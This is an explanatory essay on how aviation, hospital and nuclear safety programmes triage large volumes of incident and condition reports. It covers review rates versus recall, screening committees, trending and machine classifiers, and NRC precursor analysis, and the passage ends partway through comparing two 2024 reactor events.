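# Triage of safety reports when only a small share is reviewed in depth

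## Why most safety reports are not studied in depth

A safety report is a short written account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, in work where mistakes can injure or kill people. The writer is usually the person who noticed the problem, such as a pilot who misunderstood an instruction, a nurse who almost gave the wrong dose, or an electrician who left a tool inside a machine. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and transport regulators collect these reports, hoping to remove hazards before they cause accidents. They receive many more than their specialists can investigate, so someone first does a quick screening, or triage, to decide which reports get further work.

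Most safety reports are not studied in depth. How do safety programmes choose the few that are, and what do they miss by not studying the rest? Do the public databases, authorities and companies that now receive reports of AI incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) have the same gaps?

### Why programmes ask for small problems

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no channel for telling pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration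 (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then asked NASA, which does not police pilots, to run a national system for voluntary and confidential reports. That system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has operated since April 1976.

Near misses also make good evidence. Incidents are much more common than accidents, which investigators often have to reconstruct from incomplete facts. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that crews survive incidents and will generally describe what happened if they have some assurance of protection.

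The nuclear industry has gone furthest in collecting reports of minor problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Best Practices in Identifying, Reporting and Screening Operating Experience* (2008) advises plants to set the threshold for noticing problems "as low as practically achievable", because minor events often have the same causes as serious ones. In one of its examples, an electrician finished work on a pump motor, left, and realised several hours later that a chisel was missing from his kit. A search found it at the motor casing. He reported this, and the report was used only as an entry in a database that the plant could search for patterns.

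Asking staff to report only important problems would leave triage to the reporter, who sees one event from one position and leaves no record of a decision not to report. Some staff already make this decision themselves. Among the reasons people give for not reporting, the IAEA lists the belief that a report is unnecessary because they can handle the problem alone.

Programmes encourage people to report minor events, and they receive many such reports. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who file promptly after an inadvertent violation, provided that no crime or accident was involved and their record is clean. This gives pilots a reason to file even when there is little to learn from the event. NASA's system received about 400 reports a month in its first days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*; by April 2026 NASA put the usual figure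 above 10,000. Part of the growth comes from airlines forwarding reports electronically from their own systems. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025 to renew the agency's permission to collect reports, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100 this way.

It is unclear whether funding for reading the reports has kept pace with their number. Linda Connell, then director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, told InvestigateWest in an old, undated article that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. Budgets may well have changed since. NASA puts the cost of the contract for processing the forms at roughly $3 million a year for each of its two programmes, aviation and rail, which works out at about $24 per aviation report.

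Twenty-four dollars pays for little analysis. A later IAEA safety guide calls for a root cause analysis of any serious event at a nuclear plant. A team with at least one member formally trained in the method establishes the full sequence of events, identifies the technical, human and organisational causes, considers what could have happened, and checks whether the same condition or cause exists elsewhere in the plant. Managers from several disciplines then review the result. A plant could not do this every day for events as minor as a misplaced chisel. Even a far lighter review of every report would require many staff. NASA received 408 reports per working day in 2023, and if each took an analyst one hour (an assumption, for scale), the system would need about fifty full-time analysts for that work alone.

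Hospitals have the same problem. According to *System-wide analysis of qualitative hospital incident data*, a study of software for summarising incident reports, manual analysis is "swamped" by the volume of digital reports, so hospitals miss chances to prevent harm or act on them late.

### What "reviewed" can mean

Between the reporter's desk and a repaired machine a report can pass through six stages, and it can stop at any of them.

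| Stage | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The report arrives and gets a date | Nobody opens it |
| Read | A person takes in the account | The reader forgets it or passes nothing on |
| Coded | An analyst attaches categories, such as equipment, cause and consequence | The categories leave out the detail that mattered |
| Screened | An analyst or committee decides how much further work the report gets | An important report gets none |
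| Analysed | Qualified people work out causes, risk or wider relevance | They stop at the obvious cause |
| Acted on | Somebody repairs, redesigns, retrains or warns | The fix does not work |

Systems differ in whether they code reports before or after selecting some for closer study. The IAEA wants plants to code every event, however small, and the screening committee may decide that minor ones need nothing more. At NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days and give it a broad category. Only the reports they select are coded in detail, sometimes after a telephone call to the reporter, and added to the public database.

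People use the word "reviewed" for nearly all of these stages. Connell told InvestigateWest that a team of about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. The same article gives 20% as the share that got full processing, meaning contact with the person who filed the report, a summary and publication. FAA's *Business Rules*, an undated page of notes on the data, puts the share that enters the database at less than 20%, and the Flight Safety Foundation estimated 13% for 2008 to 2011. Depending on which stage is meant, it can be accurate to say that NASA's staff reviewed all of these reports or about one in eight. Even full processing may not count as in-depth study, since much of it is clarification and careful coding.

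Hospital reviews of incident reports also vary widely in depth. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, surveys literature that includes one hospital where a team from several disciplines interviewed the people involved in each incident and met to agree on findings. At another, a central department sometimes gave reports a brief assessment that overrode the reporter's own account of the circumstances.

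In an in-depth review, a qualified person goes beyond reading and coding a report to analyze the causes, risk or wider relevance of the reported event. The review rate is the share of reports received that get an in-depth review. A quoted review rate means little without a statement of what counted as a review.

A report can lead to action before it is fully analysed. NASA's analysts can send a warning to an airport or an agency when they spot a hazard at the first screening. They issued 36 such alerts in February 2026, when NASA received 8,846 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might overlook in bad weather. A report can also go through the whole process and change nothing. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, health workers' most common complaint about the processing of reports was that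 reporting rarely led to concrete changes, and some suspected that nobody analysed the reports at all. They could not tell whether a report had been ignored or a colleague had read it carefully and judged it minor.

### Review rate and recall

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports in a year. Twenty of them are important, meaning that an in-depth review would show a serious hazard. The staff have time to review 50 in depth, and the 50 they select by screening include 12 of the important ones.

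| | Important | Not important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed in depth | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Set aside | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The review rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of all important reports that the screening selected. In this case it selected 12 out of 20, or 60%. The other eight are missed reports, which staff set aside although an in-depth review would have shown that they were important.

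The two percentages measure different things. If the staff had picked their 50 reports at random, they could have expected to find one important report, a recall of 5%. With perfect screening, they would have found all 20 in the same number of reviews. Reviewing more reports helps little if nobody knows where to look. The eight important reports they missed are among the 950 they did not review, about one in 119, so reviewing another 50 of those at random would probably find none of them.

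A real programme cannot complete this table. Its staff know that they reviewed 50 reports, that 12 of those mattered, and that they set 950 aside. They don't know how many of the 950 were important, so they cannot estimate recall unless reviewers go back and study a random sample of those reports, called an audit sample. Review rates are easy to publish because they only require counting reports.

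### Unread reports and reports set aside

Suppose the staff in the example had read only 700 of the 1,000 reports before the year ended, and had chosen their 50 from those. If the 300 unread reports resemble the rest, about six of the twenty important ones are among them. The staff then did well to pick 12 of the 14 important reports they read. Recall is still 60%, because eight important reports got no in-depth review. But only two of those eight are missed reports in the strict sense, since nobody judged the other six.

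More reading time, from extra staff or better sorting software, might recover those six reports. New screening criteria would recover two at most. In the first version of the example, new criteria could help but hiring more readers would not, because somebody had already read every report and misjudged eight.

Backlogs and flawed screening criteria also cause different kinds of errors. A backlog leaves reports unread mostly because of when they arrived, so a hazard that produces many reports will probably show up in some that staff do read. But if the screening criteria give too little weight to a certain kind of problem, screeners will set aside the fifth report of it for the same reason as the first, and encouraging people to send more will not help.

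The IAEA's 2008 guidance allows a plant to check its reports by screening all of them, taking a representative sample, or first picking out those that may need investigation. If the plant takes a sample, some reports are never assessed individually. Under the agency's later, stricter safety guide, the screening team decides the level of analysis for every reported issue.

Analysts should be able to return to a report they set aside, but whether they can depends on what the programme keeps. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA stores a subset of the data from every report it receives, without the narrative. It destroys the originals after processing to protect the people who wrote them. An analyst who later wanted to study a report outside the public database would apparently find its categories but not its narrative.

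### When a low review rate does harm

According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), the regulator's staff set aside 85% of the plant event reports issued in 2024 at the first step. This percentage alone is not evidence of a fault. A programme that asks for reports of even minor events, such as misplaced tools, should expect to study very few of them in depth. A high review rate in such a programme might mean that staff were withholding reports or that the reviews were shallow.

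Most reports can safely go without in-depth study if a competent screener can recognise the important ones from their descriptions. This is often possible even when the event had little or no effect. In another IAEA example, an operator meant to test a steam valve on a reactor unit that was preparing to start, but closed the matching valve on the neighbouring unit, which was running at full power. He noticed at once and reopened it within seconds. The water level in a heater dipped and recovered. The screening committee still ordered a full root cause analysis, because it was plain from the description that the slip could have shut down the reactor.

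Other problems cannot be seen in any single report. The IAEA asks plants to look for faults that recur across several events, problems that cluster in certain operating modes, and small changes that accumulate over a long time. Each report in such a series may deserve to be set aside when judged alone. Repetition can even mislead. The 2008 guidance describes a plant where an alarm for loose metal parts in a steam generator sounded and then stopped. The operators thought the sensor was faulty, and when the alarm sounded and stopped several more times, they took this as confirmation. They shut the plant down only after two sensors had gone off. A nut and a pin had broken loose inside the reactor vessel, travelled to the steam generator and damaged its tubes.

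The standard response to this difficulty is to code every minor event in a database by equipment, cause and consequence. An analyst can then search for patterns that no screener could have seen, so a report that was set aside is still of some use. However, the codes for minor events may be based only on the reporter's description and the apparent cause. If two workers encounter the same hidden fault but describe it differently, their reports may be coded as unrelated, and then neither the screener nor the search will connect them.

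## How a nuclear plant sorts its own condition reports

Workers at a nuclear plant write a condition report when they notice any problem. The plant records, ranks and fixes these problems through its corrective action programme. The reports range from broken office chairs to leaks and broken pipes, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. A typical US plant may receive 10,000 or more a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a page from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association.

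### From the worker to the committee

One of the IAEA's examples shows the kind of report a plant receives. A motor-driven valve on a feedwater line had failed, probably because its stem had broken. A maintenance crew had to remove the motor while the line was still under pressure, so they fitted a device to hold the stem in place. The lead technician noticed that the retaining nut needed far too much force to loosen, stopped the work and told the supervisor. The pressure was pushing the stem out as the nut came loose, despite the device. If the crew had carried on, the stem could have shot out and damaged equipment.

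The same guidance includes a sample form for these reports. The technician fills in the first part, describing the problem, when and where it happened, and the state of the plant, and ticks a box if the problem might affect operability, meaning whether equipment can do its safety job. The supervisor then decides whether the problem is real, whether it needs further investigation, and which department should deal with it. A supervisor who sees no need for investigation has to write down why.

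The shift supervisor, who is in charge of operations at the time, completes the third part by recording whether the equipment works, does not work or might not work. This decision cannot wait for a committee, because a plant's licence limits how long the reactor may run without certain safety equipment. But the shift supervisor completes this part only if the worker or their supervisor has already raised a possible concern. If neither recognises the danger, the report goes to the next stage without an operability decision.

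Some plants have closed this gap. NEI's *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report* (2000) describes visits to six US sites that a team of industry specialists chose as good performers. At Millstone in Connecticut, qualified screeners checked every report for operability within 24 hours. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, supervisors did the first check and sent only some reports to the operations department, but a multidisciplinary group then verified the operability decisions.

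The report next goes to a screening committee. The IAEA recommends a group with experience of operations, maintenance, radiation protection and human factors, so that no one person can dismiss an important report. The committee may meet daily if there are many reports. Each department has already given its own reports a provisional rating and suggested a level of investigation, which the committee approves or changes. This saves time, but it means that the department where the problem occurred makes the first judgement of how serious it was.

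At 10,000 reports a year, a committee that met 250 times a year would have 40 reports to consider at each meeting. Assuming each meeting lasted an hour, it would have 90 seconds per report. A committee cannot rethink 40 ratings that quickly, so it probably accepts most of them and discusses the few reports that look serious.

Some members may also be absent. In one assessment described by the IAEA, attendance at the committee running a plant's operating experience programme fell from 69% in January to 54% in March, and two of the 13 department representatives came to no meetings that quarter. NEI points out that even with everyone present, the result may depend on how experienced the reviewers are and how well they know the issue. A patent for screening software, *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities*, contains almost the same statement. Both texts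 promote alternatives to manual screening, so some caution is warranted, but experience very likely makes some difference.

### Significance levels

The committee gives each report a significance level, which determines how deeply the plant will analyse it. Under the IAEA's later safety guide, which a draft guide for regulators by the IAEA (2026) still cites, screeners apply written criteria. They consider what happened, what could have happened and whether the problem could affect other parts of the plant. An event gets a root cause analysis if it has severe actual or potential consequences, or if it has significant consequences and is likely to happen again. For a moderate event, staff need only identify and correct the apparent causes, which they can establish without a full investigation.

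The 2008 guidance instead has screeners go through a checklist of 37 items. These include housekeeping and whether the event weakened a barrier against radiation, broke a procedure or repeated an earlier event. The checklist helps screeners notice things, but there is no rule for weighing one item against another, so the committee still has to use its judgement.

The IAEA also prints four schemes of significance levels, without naming the plants or companies that use them. One has these categories:

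| Category | Examples | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncontrolled release of radioactivity; serious injury to a worker | Root cause |
| 2 | Damage to fuel; loss of a safety component; major risk of serious injury | Root cause |
| 3 | Failure of a control system not related to safety; low risk of serious injury | Apparent cause |
| 4 | Minor conditions with a clear direct cause and little or no consequence | Usually none, only coding and counting |

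Staff have 60 days to finish the analyses in the first three categories. The categories are defined in words, whereas the US regulator's thresholds for risk analysis are probabilities of core damage. The scheme also lists reasons to consider moving a report up one category, such as a problem that has come back despite earlier repairs, or difficulty proving that the affected equipment works. I expect such rules to matter most for reports that look minor at first.

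The valve stem report got the lowest treatment. The IAEA judged its potential significance to be low, so the plant only needed to code it. In the agency's example of the operator who briefly closed the wrong steam valve, the error led to a full root cause analysis. Neither event did any harm, but the steam valve error could have shut down a reactor, whereas the agency judged that the stem could only have damaged equipment. A stem flying out of a pressurised valve might also hit somebody, although the crew had taken precautions, and the table puts a major risk of serious injury in category 2. Competent committees could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the stem report needs a root cause analysis.

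A high level does not always mean a danger to safety. Under another of the four schemes, staff do a root cause analysis of events that cost money or concern publications bearing the president's official seal. The lowest category in that scheme includes problems that the responsible group considers harmless based on past experience. This is reasonable when the fault is harmless, but the operators who mistook a repeated loose-parts alarm for a faulty sensor were also relying on past experience, and there was loose metal in the steam generator.

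Millstone's highest level, "level 1", was equivalent to a significant condition adverse to quality, the US term for a defect serious enough that the plant has to find its cause and prevent it from recurring. According to NEI, trained analysts from the plant's departments carried out root cause analyses with help from a mentor, who graded each analysis. An analysis had to score at least 80% before it could go to the senior managers. About six months after finishing the work to prevent a level 1 problem from recurring, the department had to review whether that work had been effective.

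### How many reports get a root cause analysis

The figures NEI collected from the six sites in 2000 show how few reports went that far. The percentages are calculated from NEI's counts, assuming each analysis dealt with one report.

| Site | Condition reports a year | Root cause analyses | Apparent cause analyses | Share with root cause | Share with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood | 5,500 | 55 | 800 | 1.0% | 16% |
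| Calvert Cliffs | 4,000 | 80 | 800 | 2.0% | 22% |
| McGuire | 4,800 | 60 | 1,600 | 1.3% | 35% |
| Millstone | 7,300 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.4% | 42% |
| Palo Verde | 3,000 | 40 | 2,600 | 1.3% | 88% |
| San Onofre | 18,000 | 20 | 600 | 0.1% | 3% |

San Onofre's 18,000 reports included everything in a single reporting system, of which the corrective action programme was one part. At the other five sites, between 1% and 2% of reports got a root cause analysis. The share that got an in-depth review is much less certain, because it depends on whether an apparent cause analysis counts, as a careful one would. If they all count, 16% of reports at Braidwood and 88% at Palo Verde got an in-depth review. Palo Verde had the fewest reports of any site, despite having three reactors instead of two, perhaps because its staff recorded fewer trivial problems in the programme.

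San Onofre had the most reports of the sites but did the fewest root cause analyses. NEI's team thought that doing only a limited number each year helped the sites' investigators concentrate on the important issues. McGuire had reduced its low-value apparent cause analyses and chose to do root cause analyses of some less serious problems, partly to keep its investigators in practice. The number of root cause analyses a plant does therefore depends on its staff and policy as well as on how many serious problems it has.

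These are old figures from sites with good reputations, so 1–2% is not an estimate for the industry today. Plants may also count differently now. The industry has since tried to lighten the programme. For example, NEI's bulletin *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program* removes some of the programme's administrative requirements.

Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also review some of a plant's corrective action documents in depth. The NRC directs them to use risk information about the plant when choosing which documents to review. This is a sensible way to look for serious problems, but it does not produce an audit sample.

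### Counting the low-ranked reports

Once a plant has coded its minor events, an analyst can compare the number of reports under each code with the number in earlier periods, which is called trending. If a plant usually gets four reports a month about wrongly labelled valves and then gets eleven in March, the analyst can see that something may have changed before studying any of them, and can then read the eleven together.

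According to the IAEA's safety guide, managers should receive trend reports at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and staff should do a root cause analysis of any significant trend.

But the count can rise for harmless reasons. Workers may have become more willing to report, or the plant may be closed for refuelling, when there is much more maintenance to go wrong. So the agency suggests comparing similar periods, such as one refuelling outage with another.

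The sites that NEI visited used trends in several ways. San Onofre's operations department picked out "spotlight" issues from minor reports and then planned observations of staff at work on those issues. Calvert Cliffs reviewed old reports, their root causes and the repairs for recurring problems, and found this especially useful for problems in the plant's culture. At Millstone, the same people regularly attended the daily screening meeting, so they could recognise a repeated problem from memory, without codes.

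Codes are useful only if people apply them consistently. In one case from the IAEA's guidance, each department had developed its own codes. Maintenance had a single code for human performance, while operations had separate codes for such things as violations, failure to follow procedures and poor communication. An analyst could not have told from the maintenance codes whether workers throughout the plant were ignoring procedures. At another plant, supervisors corrected poor work on the spot but often left the relevant database fields empty, so an analyst could not count the lapses.

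Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which codes reactor events for the US regulator, shows that better coding is possible. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes its checks. A qualified engineer codes each record and a second engineer checks it. Twice a year, software also picks a random sample for an independent quality review. The laboratory also recodes equipment failures that plants have already entered in an industry database, because the plants did not enter them with risk analysis in mind. A plant that did all this for 10,000 condition reports a year would need many more coders.

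### Ranking groups of events

An analyst with hundreds of codes will find many trends and needs a way to decide which to study first. *Operating Events Ranking Tool OPERATE* (Šimić, 2014) describes a program for this purpose from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Šimić developed it with event reports that plants had sent to the US regulator. These generally describe more serious problems than condition reports do, but a plant could use the same method on its own condition reports.

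The program groups events in five ways: by the activity under way, the direct cause, the system, the component and the root cause. An event can belong to several groups. The program then calculates seven indexes for each group:

| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The group's share of all events |
| Trend | Change in the number of events over several years |
| Extension | Hours of shutdown or prolonged outage |
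| Multiple | How many elements the events affected, and whether they had a common cause |
| Safety | Estimated relevance to safety |
| Category | Broad type of event |
| Consequences | What the events led to |

Some of these indexes matter more than others, so experts compare them in pairs, judging for instance how much more safety matters than frequency. The program uses the analytic hierarchy process to turn these comparisons into a weight for each index, then combines the weighted indexes into one ranking value for each group. The user can vary the weights, say by 30% in either direction, to see whether the same groups stay at the top. If they do, the ranking does not depend much on the experts' exact opinions.

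Frequency rankings and trends both depend on how coders classify the events. Suppose 40 of 1,000 events involve pump seals that workers fitted wrongly. If coders classify them all the same way, they form one group with 4% of the events. If coders attribute half to wear and half to poor maintenance, they form two groups with 2% each, and both rank lower on frequency than the real problem should. Inconsistent coding can also distort the trend. If coders start to prefer "poor maintenance" in the third year, the "wear" group will appear to shrink even if the fault is becoming more common.

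Varying the weights cannot reveal this mistake, since every run uses the same wrong groups. A stable ranking might give the analyst false confidence. The safety index has a related weakness, because Šimić's coders judge an event's safety relevance themselves when the report does not state it. If they underestimate a hazard, the program's results will understate it.

The method is also slow to detect new problems. Šimić recommends five complete years of data with hundreds of events, and the trend index requires at least two years. The method is good for choosing among old and recurring problems, but a dangerous fault that has produced only one report will not stand out by frequency or trend, so the screening committee has to recognise it.

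### Sorting by machine

Most utilities still reviewed and screened their reports by hand when EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, issued its guidance on automating the work. INL researchers Mandelli and Wang found in 2022 that plants were beginning to use language software, mainly to filter out reports that did not concern safety.

Developers usually train such a filter on thousands of old reports with labels such as "safety-related" and "not safety-related". The filter learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label, and can then predict the label of a new report. INL's *MIRACLE*, for instance, predicts whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality and gives a confidence score. The laboratory expects it to save a plant the equivalent of several full-time staff. Xcel, a US utility, has built its own models to identify and screen such conditions.

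A score is more useful than a yes or no because the plant can let the software sort the reports with clear scores and send the doubtful ones to people. For this reason, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical score in *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models*. They work at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, and tested a language model on labelled condition records. They want the model to support the existing manual review.

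The choice of cut-off matters. In one test of automated screening, a neural network missed none of the relevant cases in its training data. On new data, it missed 6% and had a false alarm rate of 3%. Another classifier, which combined several measures, missed 2% of the relevant new cases but had a false alarm rate of 20%. If a plant received 1,000 relevant reports a year, the first would miss about 60 and the second about 20. The second seems better for safety if staff have time to check the false alarms.

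A model that works at one company may do worse at another. In a comparison of two utilities, a model trained on the first utility's reports scored 84% on that utility's data and 77% on the second's. The second utility's model scored 90% on its own data and 75% on the first's. The drop may be due to differences in equipment, in how staff write, or in which reports they think matter. A model trained on both sets of data did at least as well as each utility's own model.

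These scores measure how often a model agrees with the labels, which for condition reports usually come from the plant's earlier screening decisions. They measure how often the model is right only if those labels are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the staff selected 12 of the 20 important ones. A model that copied their decisions exactly would score perfectly against them but miss the same eight important reports. If it selected one of those eight, the test would count this as a false alarm.

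The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio ranked signs of boric acid corrosion too low for years before workers found a cavity in the reactor vessel head in 2002. A model trained on the plant's records would probably have learned to rank those signs low as well, and would have done so more consistently than a committee, whose members change and sometimes disagree.

*A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) describes a two-stage method for finding events that challenged a plant's safety systems while its reactor was shut down. The second stage uses BERT, a language model trained on a large body of English text. It is much easier for experts to check reliably whether an old report meets the definition of such an event than to judge, years later, whether a report deserved a root cause analysis that nobody did.

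Experts can also label the test data afresh instead of relying on old decisions. They have done this for control-room log entries, which are very short. On a score that counts both misses and false alarms, a neural network reached 92.2% for reactor start-ups, 86.0% for shutdowns and 80.4% for equipment failures. Random guessing scored 66.6%, so these results are less impressive than they look.

The easiest condition reports to start with would be the model's false alarms, which are reports that a model trained on the committee's decisions flags but the committee set aside. A qualified person could study them afresh without looking at the old ratings. Some will be trivial, but the committee may have missed the importance of a few. This would not help with hazards that the committee always ranked low, because the model would have learned to rank them low too.

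## How the US nuclear regulator selects event reports for risk analysis

US nuclear plants send only a few of their problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They must file a licensee event report (LER) after certain defined events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown. The industry filed 165 LERs in 2024, far fewer than the number of condition reports a single plant may write in a year. NRC staff search the LERs for precursors, which are events or faults that raised the estimated chance of reactor core damage above a set threshold.

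The Accident Sequence Precursor Program carries out this search. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended in 1978 that analysts study precursors using formal risk analysis. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an inquiry concluded that both the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up the programme in response. When the commissioners moved it to the research office in 1998, they wanted it to stay independent of the staff who license reactors. They also told the office not to use scarce resources on incidents that carried little risk.

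INL reads the LERs, an NRC analyst reviews the ones INL passes on, and the few that remain get a detailed risk analysis.

### Five criteria for the first reading

INL compares each report with five criteria. A report that meets any one of them becomes a potential precursor and goes to an analyst.

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Complicated shutdown | An unplanned shutdown in which something else also went wrong, such as a loss of power to safety equipment, or in which some safety equipment was out of service for testing or maintenance |
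| Core damage initiator | A shutdown involving an event that could begin a path to core damage, such as a loss of offsite power, a ruptured steam generator tube or a loss of coolant |
| Failed safety equipment | The loss of at least one train of an important safety system, such as emergency power or emergency core cooling |
| Reviewer's judgement | Any other event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage |
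| Plant's own estimate | An event for which the plant itself calculated a core damage probability of at least one in a million |

A train is one of the parallel sets of equipment in a safety system. Most safety systems have two or more, so that one can fail without disabling the system.

The first three criteria are mostly lists, so different reviewers should be able to apply them in much the same way, but the lists include only problems that somebody anticipated. The fourth criterion covers everything else and depends on the reviewer's judgement. The third also requires some judgement, because reviewers may leave out failures that lasted less than a shift and do not look risky.

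About 85% of LERs meet none of the criteria. INL still reads them, except for security-related reports, which are outside the programme. This adds little cost because INL already goes through the LERs to collect other data for the NRC. The NRC's 2017 internal review, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program and Operating Experience (OpE) Program*, rates the programme's contract costs as negligible. If the programme misses an important LER, the cause is almost certainly a wrong judgement rather than a backlog.

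### What an analyst can rule out

An analyst can often show quickly that a potential precursor falls below the threshold. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the reason for each such decision. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, staff found air in the pipework of an emergency cooling system. A contractor for the plant later concluded that the system would still have worked, so the analyst set the report aside. At Hatch in Georgia, electronic noise from a failed card shut off a similar system for about four hours. The plant's licence allows it to run without that system for 14 days, so the analyst judged the risk to be low without calculating it.

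Sometimes the analyst does a quick calculation with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. At Perry in Ohio, a pipe in an emergency cooling system was leaking about 60 drops a minute. The system could probably still have worked. The analyst assumed that it had been unusable for three days, and the added chance of core damage still came to only 0.2 in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). Because even this pessimistic estimate was below the threshold, the analyst did not need to find out exactly how the leak had affected the pump.

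Other reports describe real safety problems that fall outside the programme, which measures only the risk of core damage. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, operators discovered that neither containment spray pump would have started automatically, because a test procedure did not tell staff to reset the switches. The analyst set the report aside because these pumps do not prevent core damage. They help protect the building meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

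Since 2006, analysts have also been able to use the results of NRC inspections. When inspectors find that a plant did something badly, they rate its significance by colour:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | 100 in a million or more |

A White, Yellow or Red finding that concerns core damage counts as a precursor without further analysis. The 2017 review estimated that this arrangement had saved about three full-time posts. But an analyst can't rely on the inspectors' rating if the reactor tripped (shut down suddenly), if the inspectors found no fault with the plant's work, or if they did not consider other equipment out of service at the same time.

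Such overlapping faults are called windowed events, and they can be much more dangerous together than separately. In one of the NRC's examples, a pump that removes heat from the reactor and a pump that supplies backup feedwater are each out of action for three months, and the two outages overlap for six weeks. The analyst has to assess those six weeks as a combined fault and the remaining time separately.

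To find overlaps, the analyst looks through the plant's other LERs, going back no more than a year. This search can miss overlaps for two reasons. Plants do not usually file an LER when a single train fails in a system that has several, so the analyst has to learn of these failures from inspection reports or from colleagues in the regional offices. An analyst who works quickly may also finish before the plant has filed the second report, and the programme does not redo finished analyses. The second report gets its own search for overlaps only if INL passes it on.

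### From a plant model to a probability

The remaining reports get a detailed analysis. The NRC has a computer model of each plant, with the sequences of failures that could end in core damage and the estimated probability of each failure. The analyst changes the model to match the event, for instance by treating a broken pump as certain to fail, and then considers whether the crew could have repaired the pump or used something else.

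If the reactor tripped, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the chance of core damage given the event that happened. Here is a much simplified example with invented numbers. A plant loses its outside electricity supply. Core damage now requires both diesel generators to fail, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the crew to fail to restore power in time, which has a chance of 1 in 100. The loss of power really happened, so the analyst treats it as certain and multiplies the other two:

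CCDP = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10 in a million

If equipment was broken but the reactor did not trip, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period it was unavailable. Suppose one generator at the same plant did not work for 90 days, and the chance of losing outside power in that time was 1 in 100. With one generator broken, the chance of having no working generator when one is needed rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

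- With both generators: 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.1 in a million
- With one generator: 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 2 in a million
- ΔCDP = 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 in a million

The programme's threshold for broken equipment is a ΔCDP of 1 in a million, so this fault is a precursor. If the plant had found it after 30 days, the ΔCDP would have been about 0.6 in a million and the fault would not have counted as a precursor.

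This is a reasonable way to measure how much danger a fault created, but it can understate how much can be learned from an error about how staff work. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of an emergency cooling system while the other train was out of service for maintenance. Both trains were unavailable for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve, but another operator might not notice the same mistake for an hour. Inspectors rated the error Green, and the programme's analyst accepted the rating. In the IAEA's steam valve example, a similar slip led to a full root cause analysis.

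The analysis can also understate the risk of very long-lasting faults, because analysts count at most one year of exposure. Of the 90 precursors that involved degraded equipment between 2009 and 2018, 23 had existed for at least a decade, and nine of those dated from when the plant was built. The NRC compensates with a separate yearly index that counts a fault's risk in every year the fault existed.

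The NRC calls a precursor "important" if its probability of core damage is at least 100 in a million, which is higher than most plants' modeled probability of core damage for an entire year. At 1,000 in a million, a precursor is "significant", and the NRC reports it to Congress. The most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002.

A second analyst and a manager check every evaluation of a potential precursor, including the quick ones that end with the report being set aside. Plants have 30 days to comment on the analysis of a precursor.

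### Why the riskier of two events did not count

For reactor trips, the NRC sets a plant's threshold at 1 in a million or the CCDP for a trip in which the plant permanently loses its normal feedwater and condenser, its usual means of removing heat, whichever is higher. Since 1988, a threshold of this kind has kept ordinary trips, in which all the safety equipment works, from counting as precursors.

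Two events from 2024 had surprising results under this rule.

| | Waterford, Louisiana | South Texas 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March | 24 July |
| Event | Transformer fire and partial loss of offsite power | Loss of offsite power |
| CCDP | 6 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Plant's threshold | 18 in a million | 4 in a million or lower |
| Precursor? | No | Yes |

At Waterford, a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, so half of the plant's safety equipment lost its outside power and a diesel generator supplied it instead. Then the valves that control feedwater failed to respond automatically. Too much water flowed into the steam generators and cooled the reactor, which lowered the pressure enough to trigger the signal for emergency injection, but the pressure recovered before any water was injected. The fire brigade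 put out the fire in 41 minutes.

At South Texas, the reactor tripped when it lost offsite power, and the diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. Hunter does not list the unit's threshold, but it must be no higher than 4 in a million, because the event counted.

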